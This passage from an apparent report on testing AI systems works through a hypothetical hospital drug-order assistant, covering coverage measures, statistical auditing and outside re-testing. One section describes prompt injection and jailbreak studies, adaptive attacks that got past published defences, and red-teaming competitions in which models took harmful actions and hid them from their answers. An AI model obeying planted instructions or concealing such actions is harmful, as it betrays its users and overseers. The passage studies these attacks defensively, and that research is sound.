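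The last use is to check that old failures have not come back. The developer keeps every order the assistant got wrong and reruns them all after each retraining. Passing shows only that the assistant handles those orders correctly, and the developer has probably trained it on them.

### Finding faults or measuring reliability

Software engineers argued over these two purposes of testing long before machine learning was widely used. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) calls them debug testing, which uses adversarial tests to find failures and fix them, and operational testing, which uses representative tests. Most of industry relied on debug testing. Supporters of the Cleanroom development method largely dropped it, arguing that formal methods prevent most faults and that random tests find the rest in proportion to how often they would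 cause trouble. Developers of flight-control software found the idea of giving up debug testing deeply disturbing, and one prominent testing expert said Cleanroom led to false confidence.

Frankl and colleagues asked which approach leaves a better program after the same number of tests, if programmers fix every failure the tests reveal. They divided a program's failures into failure regions, each a set of inputs that a single fix would cure. Let qᵢ be the probability that a real demand falls in region i, and dᵢ the probability that a debug test does. A region survives T debug tests with probability (1 − dᵢ)ᵀ, so the expected error rate after testing and fixing is

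Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ.

For operational testing, dᵢ equals qᵢ. If a program has only one failure region, debug testing does better when d is larger than q, and most testers have that case in mind. With several regions, the result depends on which ones the tester is good at finding.

In their worked example, a program fails on 1.5% of demands. One large failure region covers 1% of demands, and five small ones cover 0.1% each. The team can run six tests and wants to reduce the error rate to 1%, which requires finding either the large region or all five small ones. The debug tester runs one test in each of six suspect areas. The test aimed at the large region has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting it, the same as a random test. The last two columns give the chance of finding at least one region and the chance of reaching the target.

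| Method, and the chance that a debug test hits its small region | Finds something | Reaches the target |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 9% | 5.8% |
| Debug testing, 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Debug testing, 70% | 99.8% | 17.6% |
| Debug testing, 50% | 96.9% | 4.1% |
| Debug testing, 100% for four regions and 1% for the fifth | 100% | 2.0% |

A debug tester who is right half the time about where the small faults lie will almost certainly find a fault, but is less likely to reach the target than someone who picks inputs at random. If there are hundreds of these small faults, a team could find and fix them for months and hardly change the error rate. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare".

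Other cases favour debug testing, at least for a while. In one with 20 regions, 400 debug tests reduce the expected error rate from 0.29% to 0.226%, while 400 operational tests reduce it only to 0.25%, because the debug tester is good at finding the one large region. After about 1,300 tests the two methods give the same error rate. After 10,000, operational testing has reached 0.07% but debug testing only 0.19%, with nearly all the small regions still in place. For a program that already fails extremely rarely, random tests will almost never hit a failure, so debug testing is the only way to improve it further, though it can't demonstrate how reliable the program has become.

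All of this assumes that each fix removes the whole region of failing inputs, creates no new failures, and is the same whichever kind of test revealed the fault. These assumptions are generous for ordinary software, and retraining a model breaks them because it also changes the model's other answers. The case for using adversarial testing to improve a program is therefore weaker for a trained model, though adding the failures to the training data may still help.

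Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, explain why so many engineers regard a long and fruitless search for faults as good evidence of safety. These engineers are not estimating an error rate. They want to become more confident that the program contains no dangerous fault at all, and if it contains none, it will never fail dangerously however long it runs. The chance that a program survives T demands is

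P(no faults) + P(faults) · P(no failure in T demands, given faults).

An airliner type might make 3.6 million flights over its career. Even if its makers could demonstrate that a critical system fails on no more than one flight in ten million, the chance of at least one failure over that career could still be 30%. An assessor who is 90% sure that the system has no dangerous fault can put that chance at 10% or less.

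Bertolino and Strigini think a claim of perfection is plausible for a very simple program that engineers have checked exhaustively, or for one specific kind of failure that a proof has ruled out. For a trained model that checks drug orders, the probability of having no faults is practically zero, so only the error rate matters. Adversarial tests may support a claim of perfection for a short handwritten rule that guards the model, but not for the model itself.

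They also recommend some realistic testing to people who believe a program can be perfect, because being 99% sure that it is perfect doesn't show how bad it would be if it were not. The first version of the Space Shuttle's software had a fault that would cause a synchronisation error in more than one start-up in 100. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a fault that was certain to lose the mission, and any realistic test would have revealed it.

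### Looking for failures while keeping count

Guerriero and colleagues tried to find failures and estimate accuracy with one set of tests. Their method, DeepEST, samples a large pool of unlabeled inputs from real use. Labeling takes a lot of work, so the tester can label only a small sample. DeepEST picks the first input at random. After that, it picks about one input in five at random and the rest from those that look likely to fail, either because the network has low confidence in its answer or because the input is unlike the training data. It favors likely failures more strongly when an input it has already picked looks suspicious. The probability of picking each input is known, so the method can correct its accuracy estimate for this preference.

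Guerriero and colleagues ran DeepEST on five image classifiers, 30 times each, with 200 labelled inputs per run. One digit-reading network got 132 of the 10,000 pictures in the pool wrong. On average, random sampling found fewer than three of these errors, and the confidence-guided version of DeepEST found 65. On the network that sorted photographs into 100 classes, random sampling found 57 errors and the confidence-guided version found 131. They reported that DeepEST found 5 to 30 times as many errors as random sampling, but the gain was much smaller on the less accurate networks.

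The accuracy estimates were less consistent. A version that combined confidence with distance from the training data was more precise than random sampling on three of the classifiers and less precise on the other two. On one of those two, the version that found the most errors had about seven times the mean squared error of random sampling. Testers therefore still have to decide whether finding failures or knowing the error rate matters more. Guerriero and colleagues note that random samples often overestimated the networks' accuracy. For the most accurate network, 18 of 30 small samples contained no errors, which gave an estimated accuracy of 100% when the true figure was 99.05%.

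The hospital could use a method like this on its own records, but not on the developer's 1,000 orders, because nobody knows how likely the developer's staff were to think of any particular order.

### Tests chosen in the light of earlier results

People who test AI systems seldom fix their plan in advance. They try a few cases, see a failure, try more like it, and stop when they are satisfied, often with only 10 to 50 cases. This makes ordinary significance tests unreliable, because someone who recalculates one after every case will eventually find "proof" of a fault in a sound system. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows what a tester may still conclude.

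They don't try to estimate the overall error rate, because tests aimed at weak spots can't supply one. They define a failure mode instead. It is a group of inputs that makes up at least a share ε of real use and on which the system scores below a threshold q. Say the hospital sets ε at 5% and q at 99%. Two opposing claims are then open to test:

- The model's claim is that no failure mode exists, so that the assistant gets at least 99% right on every group of orders that makes up 5% or more of the total.
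- The auditor's claim is that the auditor's way of choosing groups will lead to a failure mode within a budget of m tests and stay on failing groups from then on.

The assistant has a failure mode if the results refute the model's claim, but it has only passed this particular audit if they refute the auditor's.

The auditor gathers evidence by betting against the claim that the assistant is right 99% of the time. It starts with one imaginary pound and picks a group of orders where it suspects more errors, such as those for patients with weak kidneys. It draws a random order from that group and bets that the assistant is right only 90% of the time there. Each result multiplies the money by the probability of that result at 90% accuracy divided by its probability at 99%. A wrong answer multiplies it by 0.10/0.01 = 10, and a right answer by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. If the assistant is right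 99% of the time in that group, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.90/0.99) + 0.01 × 10 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the assistant is right more often than that, the auditor loses money on average.

A gambler who makes only fair or losing bets has at most a one in 20 chance of ever turning one pound into 20, however the gambler chooses each bet and decides when to stop. So if the auditor's money reaches 20 pounds, the auditor can reject the claim made for the model with at most a 5% risk of condemning a sound system. For a risk of α, the limit is 1/α pounds. With the numbers above, two wrong answers among the first 18 orders are enough to reach 20 pounds. Zhou and colleagues call this kind of running total an e-process. They also give versions that adjust the size of the bet to earlier results, or that allow for an auditor who needs time to find the weak spot.

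Passing the assistant takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that no method can do better than guessing at rejecting the auditor's claim before the budget of m tests has run out. Until then, an auditor who is about to find a failure mode can get exactly the same results as one who never will. From test m onwards, the auditor's opponent bets the other way and gains money with each right answer. At a threshold of 99%, a right answer can multiply the opponent's money by at most 1/0.99, so it takes about 300 right answers in a row to reach 20 pounds. The 3/n formula also requires about 300 failure-free tests for an error rate of 1%, so choosing tests along the way does not reduce the number needed to pass.

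How much a pass shows depends on the auditor's strategy. Zhou and colleagues call a strategy asymptotically consistent if, as the testing budget grows, it is certain to settle on a failing group whenever one exists. Random sampling combined with a model that learns where the errors lie can meet this condition, but a person working through a list of favourite tricks does not. Even with a consistent strategy, a pass means that the system has no failure mode only in the limit of an unlimited budget, so no finite audit can fully guarantee it.

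Their experiments used 448 graduate-level science questions and a simulated AI system that did badly in chemistry. Weak auditors, who followed a plan fixed in advance, often missed the chemistry problem and passed the system. An auditor who knew about the problem from the start could expose it in 15 to 25 questions. When the system had no weakness, better auditors needed more questions to pass it, because they kept finding the groups where it did worst.

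They also audited a real system that used a language model to extract facts about patients' lives, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% of the time depending on the category. The automated auditor had no access to the categories, but it still drew most of its cases from the weak ones.

Under this definition of a failure mode, the hospital can miss errors on its hard orders, because they are only 2% of its total and a group has to reach 5% to count. Suppose the assistant gets 10% of the hard orders wrong and no others. Any group large enough to count must also include ordinary orders, so its error rate can be at most 4%. With a threshold of 95% accuracy, the hospital would find no failure mode, even though the assistant would make 400 errors a year on its most dangerous orders. The hospital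 can choose a smaller minimum group size, ε, but rarer groups are harder to find and require a larger budget.

The method also requires random draws from within each suspected group. Zhou and colleagues allow auditors who have no real data to write their own cases, but the conclusion is then weaker. A failure may belong to a group much rarer than ε, and a pass applies only to real use as the auditor imagines it. The developer's 1,000 invented orders are this weaker kind of evidence, and would be even if an outsider had written them.

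## How test coverage is measured and what it is worth

Coverage is the share of items on a list that the tests exercise, and somebody has to draw up that list. It may contain lines of a program, parts of a neural network, combinations of operating conditions, or situations on a road or a ward. A figure of 100% means that the tests reached every item on the list. It does not show whether the list was complete or how often each item comes up in real use. The developer of the hospital assistant could claim that its 1,000 orders cover everything that matters, even though they do not measure an error rate, but that claim would depend on how complete its list was.

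### Lines, branches and paths

For ordinary software, test coverage is the share of the program's own parts that the tests run. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual measures. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests run. Edge coverage, or branch coverage, is the share of branches they take at the program's decision points. Path coverage is the share of complete routes they follow through the program. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions in a row has 40 branches, which two tests can cover if every decision goes one way in the first test and the other way in the second. The same program has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, paths.

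Suppose the developer adds a hand-coded rule to the assistant that blocks any order above a child's maximum dose, but the programmer enters the limit as 500 milligrams instead of 50. Two tests, one with 5 milligrams and one with 600, run every line and every branch of the rule, and both pass despite the error. Coverage would still be 100% if nobody had written a rule for patients with weak kidneys, because it measures only the code that exists.

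Code coverage is even less informative for a trained model. A neural network runs as a fixed series of multiplications and additions, and practically every input goes through the same ones. A single test input therefore gives almost full coverage, but code coverage doesn't measure what the model learned, which is stored in its weights.

### Counting neurons

A neuron is a unit in a network that combines numbers from the previous layer into one output. Pei and colleagues, in *DeepXplore* (2017), proposed counting neurons instead of lines:

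neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test) / (all neurons).

DeepXplore used neuron coverage to steer a search for failures. For each of five datasets, including handwritten digits, dashboard-camera pictures and possibly malicious PDF files, it took three networks trained for the same task. The search starts from an input that all three classify alike and changes it step by step until one network disagrees with the others, while also trying to activate a neuron that no earlier test had activated. Pictures may change only in ways a camera could produce, such as different light or black spots that imitate dirt on the lens. Disagreement between the networks serves as the test oracle, so nobody has to label the new inputs, but the search can't detect an error that all three networks share.

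Testers choose the output threshold above which a neuron counts as covered, and that choice greatly affects the coverage they measure. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the coverage that unaltered test images achieved on eight networks. With neuron outputs scaled from 0 to 1, average coverage was 86% at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at 0.75.

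In an early critique, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li and colleagues argued that previous studies had attributed the discovery of faults to high coverage when it was probably due to the search method. Methods like DeepXplore look for inputs that fool a network, so they find failures whether or not coverage rises. Li and colleagues also found that these inputs occur throughout the finely divided space that the coverage measures define, while natural inputs are very sparse in it.

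Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether attacks succeed more often when coverage is higher. They generated 2,095 suites of 100 pictures each with two standard attack methods, which alter a picture slightly until the network gets it wrong. To raise coverage, they added to the attack a term that spreads activity more evenly over the neurons in a layer. They correlated coverage with the share of attacks that succeeded, for each network, each attack method and each of four thresholds. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. On average, 65% of attacks succeeded without the extra term and 35% with the term at its highest weight. Suites with higher coverage also tended to contain less natural pictures.

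The experiment's design causes some of that drop, because a search with two aims usually does worse at each. A "defect" here was also a successful attack, so the experiment can't show whether suites with higher coverage catch more ordinary mistakes. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the target when generating tests, though they don't call it useless.

Yan and colleagues tested whether coverage helps in repairing networks. Using eight networks and three datasets, they retrained networks on test inputs that reached different levels of coverage and found that higher coverage did not steadily improve accuracy under attack. Networks retrained on coverage-guided inputs resisted the method that had produced those inputs but not standard attacks. They suggest this is because running a new statement exercises a new piece of a program's function, whereas a neuron's output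 varies continuously and the meaning may lie in the pattern of all the outputs together.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that high neuron coverage implies that the tests exercised many of the features the network learned in training, so it may only show that the test set has the same biases as the training set. A better formula would not remove this problem. If the assistant's training orders included no newborns, it may have no neuron that responds to them, and a test suite without newborns could still activate every neuron.

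### What came after neuron coverage

Most later measures use a more detailed list of what the tests should reach. Some divide the range of outputs that each neuron produced in training into sections and count how many sections the tests reach. Others count outputs beyond that range. Surprise coverage compares the network's internal response to each test with its responses to the training data, and checks whether the tests range from familiar to unfamiliar. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) takes into account how important the parts of each layer are.

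In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage, which measures how widely neurons' outputs vary, separately and together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that this number can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the suite still contains the first two. Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any test that would lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In this example, the result is 62.5 if the ±5 tests run first and 100 if the ±10 tests do. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same pictures 20 times and tested real networks, the lowest value was up to 10.4% below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to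 decide when to stop.

Kim and colleagues want a coverage measure to keep the properties it has in ordinary software. It should never fall when tests are added, should not depend on their order, and should have an upper limit. They also want researchers to judge each measure by whether it responds to real or planted faults, because a suite made only of unusual cases may find many faults and still have low coverage.

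No measure has become an accepted replacement for neuron coverage. The experiments mostly used image classifiers that were tiny by today's standards, so they are weak evidence about a large model that reads drug orders. Kim and colleagues describe an alternative that compresses the inputs into a small set of features and counts how many combinations of features the tests reach, without looking at the neurons. They report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection.

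### Combinations of operating conditions

The hospital can also list the conditions of use without access to the assistant's internal workings. If it describes each order by ten conditions, such as the patient's age, kidney function and number of other drugs, and divides each condition into four values, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At two minutes an order, a pharmacist would need about 35,000 hours to mark one test of each.

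Combinatorial testing reduces the work by requiring only that every pair of values appears in at least one test. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 720 pairs of values in all. One order covers 45 of them. The hospital therefore needs at least 16 orders, and in practice a few dozen are enough. With 30 orders it could report that it has covered 100% of pairs.

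Those 30 orders leave most of the possible combinations of three values untested. There are 120 ways to choose three conditions and 64 ways to assign values to them, which makes 7,680 combinations, and 30 orders can cover at most 3,600. If the assistant fails only when the patient is over 80, has weak kidneys and takes more than ten other drugs, 30 orders chosen without that combination in mind would miss it about 62% of the time.

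Even the covered pairs each appear in only about two of the 30 orders. Two tests may be enough for a conventional program in which a certain pair of values always triggers the fault. But a trained model may fail on only one in five orders with that pair, because other details of the order also matter, and two tests would then miss the weakness 64% of the time. The tests also deliberately vary only the ten listed conditions, and the developer who assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS would not have listed GPS.

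Pairwise suites also ignore how often each value occurs. Wiesbrock points out that combinatorial selection picks about as many examples of a rare value as of a common one. Suppose that in each of the ten conditions one value accounts for 90% of orders, and that the conditions are independent. The most common combination then makes up 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of all orders. Together with the 30 combinations that differ from it in only one condition, it makes up 74%. The pairwise suite may contain none of these 31 combinations, while about 22 orders in a random sample of 30 would match one of them. However, the random sample would miss most pairs of rare values.

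### Scenarios and the four areas of ISO 21448

A list of conditions describes one moment, but many dangers develop over time. Testers of automated vehicles therefore list scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. In a clinical scenario, one doctor might order a blood thinner on Monday and another might add a painkiller on Tuesday, a combination that can cause bleeding. Scenario coverage is the share of listed scenarios that the tests include.

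Each scenario on such a list has many possible versions. Wiesbrock, whose example is a driverless train, distinguishes an abstract test case, such as "a fast car", from a concrete case that a simulator can run. The concrete case uses a speed drawn at random from the range that "fast" means, such as 87 km/h from a range of 50 to 150. If a tester counts the scenario as covered after that one run, the system remains untested at 140 km/h.

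ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, for example because a camera can't see against a low sun. Engineers who apply it sort scenarios by whether they know about the scenario and whether the vehicle's behaviour in it creates a hazard.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
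| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The areas are specific to each vehicle, since the same low sun may be harmless to a car that also has radar. Once engineers know a scenario is hazardous (area 2), they can test it, improve the system, or exclude the scenario from the operational design domain. If the remedy works, the scenario moves to area 1. The aim is to make the remaining risk from areas 2 and 3 acceptably small.

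Area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, is difficult to test because nobody can write a test for a scenario nobody has thought of, and a coverage figure counts only the scenarios already listed. Engineers reduce area 3 by exposing the system to conditions they did not choose, such as long drives on public roads, in the hope of finding scenarios they had not anticipated. Each discovery moves a scenario into area 2, the known hazardous scenarios, but doesn't show how many remain undiscovered. A developer who retrains the model also has to classify the known scenarios again.

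### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statisticians have a way to estimate how much of real use lies outside a log. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If a log holds n demands drawn at random from real use, and N₁ kinds of demand appear in it exactly once, then

estimated share of future demands of kinds not in the log = N₁ / n.

Suppose the hospital sorts 10,000 logged orders into kinds by its ten conditions and finds 40 kinds that appear exactly once. The estimated share of future orders whose kind is not in the log is 40/10,000, or 0.4%, which is about 800 of next year's 200,000 orders.

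This works because the next order to arrive is in much the same position as one picked at random from the log, provided it comes from the same source. The picked order's kind is missing from the other 9,999 only if that order is the sole example of its kind, which is true of 40 orders in 10,000. The standard error is roughly √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where N₂ is the number of kinds that appear exactly twice. If N₂ is 20, the true share probably lies between 0.2% and 0.6%.

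This calculation fails if the log is not representative. The developer's suite of 50 templates with 20 variants each may have no kind that appears only once, in which case the formula would put the unseen share at zero. If the developer had written 1,000 orders of 1,000 different kinds, the formula would put it at 100%. Both figures reflect how the developer wrote its tests, not the hospital's orders. A car maker that stores only the moments its software flagged as odd would overestimate the unseen share, and a hospital that logged only July would have no data on the drugs it uses in flu season.

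The estimate covers areas 3 and 4 together because it does not show whether the assistant would fail on the unseen kinds of order. Even if the assistant failed on all of them, those failures would add only about 0.4 percentage points to its error rate. But the estimate depends on how the hospital defines a kind. If the hospital sorted orders only by ward, every kind would appear many times and the estimated unseen share would be zero. Two orders of the same kind can also differ in something nobody recorded, such as a herbal remedy the patient takes at home, and the estimate does not account for any danger that results.

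### Conditions with probabilities attached

Wiesbrock tries to combine coverage and frequency in one description of the operational design domain. He uses an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur and their properties, to divide the domain into classes, and assigns each class the probability that it occurs in use. A tester can then draw representative tests from the description and report what share of real use the tested classes make up, which is more useful than the number of classes tested.

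Nobody could write down a probability for each of a million combinations, so in Wiesbrock's method the modeller gives only the frequency of each condition on its own, such as how often it snows in Germany, and describes how the conditions depend on each other. For instance, it does not snow when it is warm, and the temperature rises towards midday and then falls. An algorithm then finds combination probabilities that reproduce the separate frequencies and fit the stated dependencies as closely as possible. The modeller can add noise where a dependency is loose.

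The model also lets a tester fix one condition and draw the others in realistic proportions. Wiesbrock imagines a detector that is allowed to miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average just about meets the requirement, but testing each group separately reveals that the rate for dark-skinned people is twice the limit.

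The weak point is the source of the probabilities. Wiesbrock takes them from meteorological and railway institutes and from statistics on the web, and otherwise assumes that all values are equally likely. His demonstration model also ignores that drivers usually slow down near a level crossing. National weather figures may be wrong for one mountain railway line, and dependencies between conditions are harder to find than their separate frequencies. If 10% of the hospital's patients have weak kidneys and 10% take more than ten drugs, then 1% have both when the two are independent, and 10% when they always occur together. The upper confidence bound from tests drawn from the model is only as reliable as the modeller's estimate of how often such conditions occur together.

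Wiesbrock supports using rough weights rather than none with a simple experiment in which they gave better results than combinatorial selection. A railway research project has also run an exploratory trial of the approach. It still needs an in-depth trial on a real AI system, with a comparison against conventional methods. A modeller can check the frequencies against real logs, but anything missing from the ontology has a probability of zero in the model, so no test drawn from the model will include it.

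## Experiments in which outsiders re-test systems that passed their developers' tests

A developer can test only for failures its staff thought of, and an outsider may think of others. The hospital could ask a toxicologist who has never met the developer's staff to write 1,000 dangerous orders, then compare the assistant's score on them with its perfect score on the developer's orders. Researchers have run similar experiments on ordinary software, image classifiers and language models. The outsider usually finds many more failures, although part of the difference comes from how hard the outsider tries, how scorers count failures, and mistakes in the tests.

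### Different people, the same mistakes

An outsider helps only if she overlooks different things from the developer. Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment gives reason to doubt that she will, because 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Butler and Finelli, the versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, so independent failures would have coincided on about 170 of the million test inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at 99% confidence. Later experiments by other researchers led to the same conclusion, although there was some debate about how far to trust the work.

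A plausible explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. The experiment did not involve testers, but testers often read the same specification as the programmers and learned from the same textbooks. Suppose the assistant mishandles 2% of the kinds of dangerous order, and the toxicologist leaves 10% of the kinds off her list. If the two gaps are unrelated, only 0.2% of the kinds are both mishandled and untested. If both gaps exist because the standard references barely cover newborns, all of the mishandled 2% could be missing from her list, and the assistant would pass her tests too. The outsider's having different training and sources therefore matters more than her having a different employer.

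### Defences that failed under a second attack

The longest record of outside re-testing concerns defences against deliberate attack. In the 2010s researchers learned to make classifiers mislabel pictures by altering them so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Others published defences, tested them and reported high accuracy under attack. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a literature review combined with a testing toolkit, reports that Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from a single 2018 conference, and that in 2020 Croce and Hein ran the same four automated attacks on more than 50 defended classifiers. In all but one case, accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had claimed, often by more than ten percentage points. Talluri attributes the inflated claims to poorly tuned attacks and to defences that hid the signal the attacks used without removing the weakness.

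Language models brought two new problems, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its maker forbids. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, a web page or, for the hospital assistant, a referral letter. Developers usually test defences against a fixed collection of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but in the re-test the rate was above 90% for most of the 12.

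MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of attacks, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96%. They also tested two defences that change the wording or layout of the model's instructions. Standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while their own succeeded more than 95% of the time. The most resistant of the four filters they tested, a separate model that screens text for attacks, let 71% through. Another defence relied partly on a hidden prompt that attackers were not supposed to know. Secrecy gave little protection, since the attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers did not know about the defence and 95% of the time when they did.

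The researchers also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

The 2% and 96% figures measure different things, so the jump between them does not mean that the original developers misreported anything. The 2% is the success rate of a fixed list of old attacks, while the 96% is the share of cases in which a persistent attacker eventually gets through. One method that Nasr and colleagues used on other defences gave the attacking program 32 sessions of five tries for each case, or 160 tries in all. If every try had an independent 2% chance of working, 160 tries would break 96% of the cases without any improvement in the attacks. In practice the program also learned from its failures. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know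 whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it took, so their percentages don't show how hard an attack would be.

Other re-tests had similar results. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues, in *Adaptive attacks*, got past all eight of the injection defences they examined, each more than half the time. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a program that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The one defence that held was a filter in ordinary code that checked each response before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

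These attacks, like the developer's 1,000 orders, do not establish an upper bound on the error rate in real use. The better reason to trust the filter is that an engineer can read its code and see what it blocks. But it protects only against leaks it can recognise, just as a handwritten dose limit protects only against overdoses.

### Public competitions

Competitions bring in many more outsiders. In March and April 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran one with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and sponsors that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break rules in 44 simulated jobs, such as handling medical records or shopping for a customer. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants got every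 model to commit every kind of violation at least once. Larger and more capable models were not consistently harder to break.

Zou and colleagues then kept 4,700 of the successful attacks as a test suite. One attempt per violation produced 20% to 60% of the violations, depending on the model, and ten attempts produced nearly all of them on most models. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the competition.

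A successor competition covered only instructions hidden in material the model reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 464 participants and about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the model take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

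For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ideas. When the contest closed, any estimate of how many weaknesses remained would therefore have been a guess.

Dziemian and colleagues also re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. If a developer collects attacks that broke an early version of its system and reports that the finished version resists them all, it may have shown only that the early version was weak. The attacks did not always work again even on the model they had first broken, so an order that the assistant handles correctly once may still go wrong the next time.

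Neither competition can be set directly against a developer's score. The organisers wrote new scenarios, and the developers' published figures come from other tests with other rules. (Some of the developers also paid for the contests, and whether that affects a verdict is a separate question.)

### An outsider who found almost nothing

Outside tests can also favour the developer. In a single-author preprint, *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) re-tested published attacks on AI systems that operate a web browser, which had reported success rates of 42% to 98%. Saban rewrote the attacks by hand from their descriptions and tried them on two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of the 140 attempts succeeded. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 2.1% on the success rate. Saban reports 2.6%, based on a stricter two-sided confidence interval.

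The bound applies to attacks like Saban's in the browser tasks he built. When he tested the same two models as coding assistants, one kind of attack succeeded in all 40 attempts on Sonnet 4.6, and the highest rate on GPT-5.4 was 79 out of 100. He concludes that the developers had hardened their models mainly where attackers had been most active. So a good result for the hospital's assistant on typed orders would not extend to scanned letters, even though the same model reads both.

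Saban also tried a simple automated attacker, which failed in all 100 tries, with at most five per case. He acknowledges that a stronger attacker with more tries might succeed. Testers who report no failures, like those who report successful attacks, therefore have to give the number of tries, and they should also say whether they could learn from each one.

Re-testing also requires access to the original model and test cases. In four of the six published attack studies Saban examined, the main model was no longer available and the exact attack texts had never been released. He had planned to test one of the original models, but its maker withdrew it first. A hospital that wants an outsider to check the developer's figures would need a contract that guarantees access to the test cases and the exact version of the model.

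### What counts as a failure

The same results can produce very different percentages. Both competitions published enough to show this:

| Successes as a share of | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Sessions, or attempts that participants sent in for judging | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| Scenarios broken at least once, by model | 100% for every model | 35% to 100% |

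In the second competition, participants saw the model's response before deciding whether to submit it, so they mostly left out attempts that had clearly failed. This alone raises the measured success rate fourfold. For Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% of attempts succeeded, yet participants broke the model in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). Both figures are accurate, but quoting only one could make the model seem either safe or vulnerable.

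A developer's figure can look worse than an outsider's. Saban cites Anthropic's own result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which failed in 49% of browser scenarios when the attacker could try repeatedly. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the same model failed on 1.0% of attempts. The scenarios and attacks were different, but repetition could account for the whole gap, since about 68 independent attempts at 1% each would break half of the scenarios. Comparing such figures requires checking whether they count scenarios or attempts.

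The published rate also depends on how harm is defined. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but the published rate is 8.5% because only about half of those cases also met the scorers' other conditions, mainly that the answer hide what had happened. The organisers wanted to study concealment. But a hospital would also count an order that the assistant wrongly cleared and openly reported, so 16% is the better figure for its purposes.

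The scoring program is a test oracle, and it can be wrong. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacking program sometimes scored highly by exploiting the scoring formula without achieving anything, so they checked the successful attacks by hand. In their contest, human judges settled appeals when the automatic check got a result wrong. Saban dropped a banking task from his count because the correct account balance had changed during the experiment. If he had kept it, he would have reported two successes in 158 attempts instead of none in 140.

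### Faults in the tests themselves

Widely used and checked test suites can still contain many errors. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, each with hidden tests for checking a model's fix. OpenAI produced it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an older set and keeping those that passed. Developers then used it widely to compare their models.

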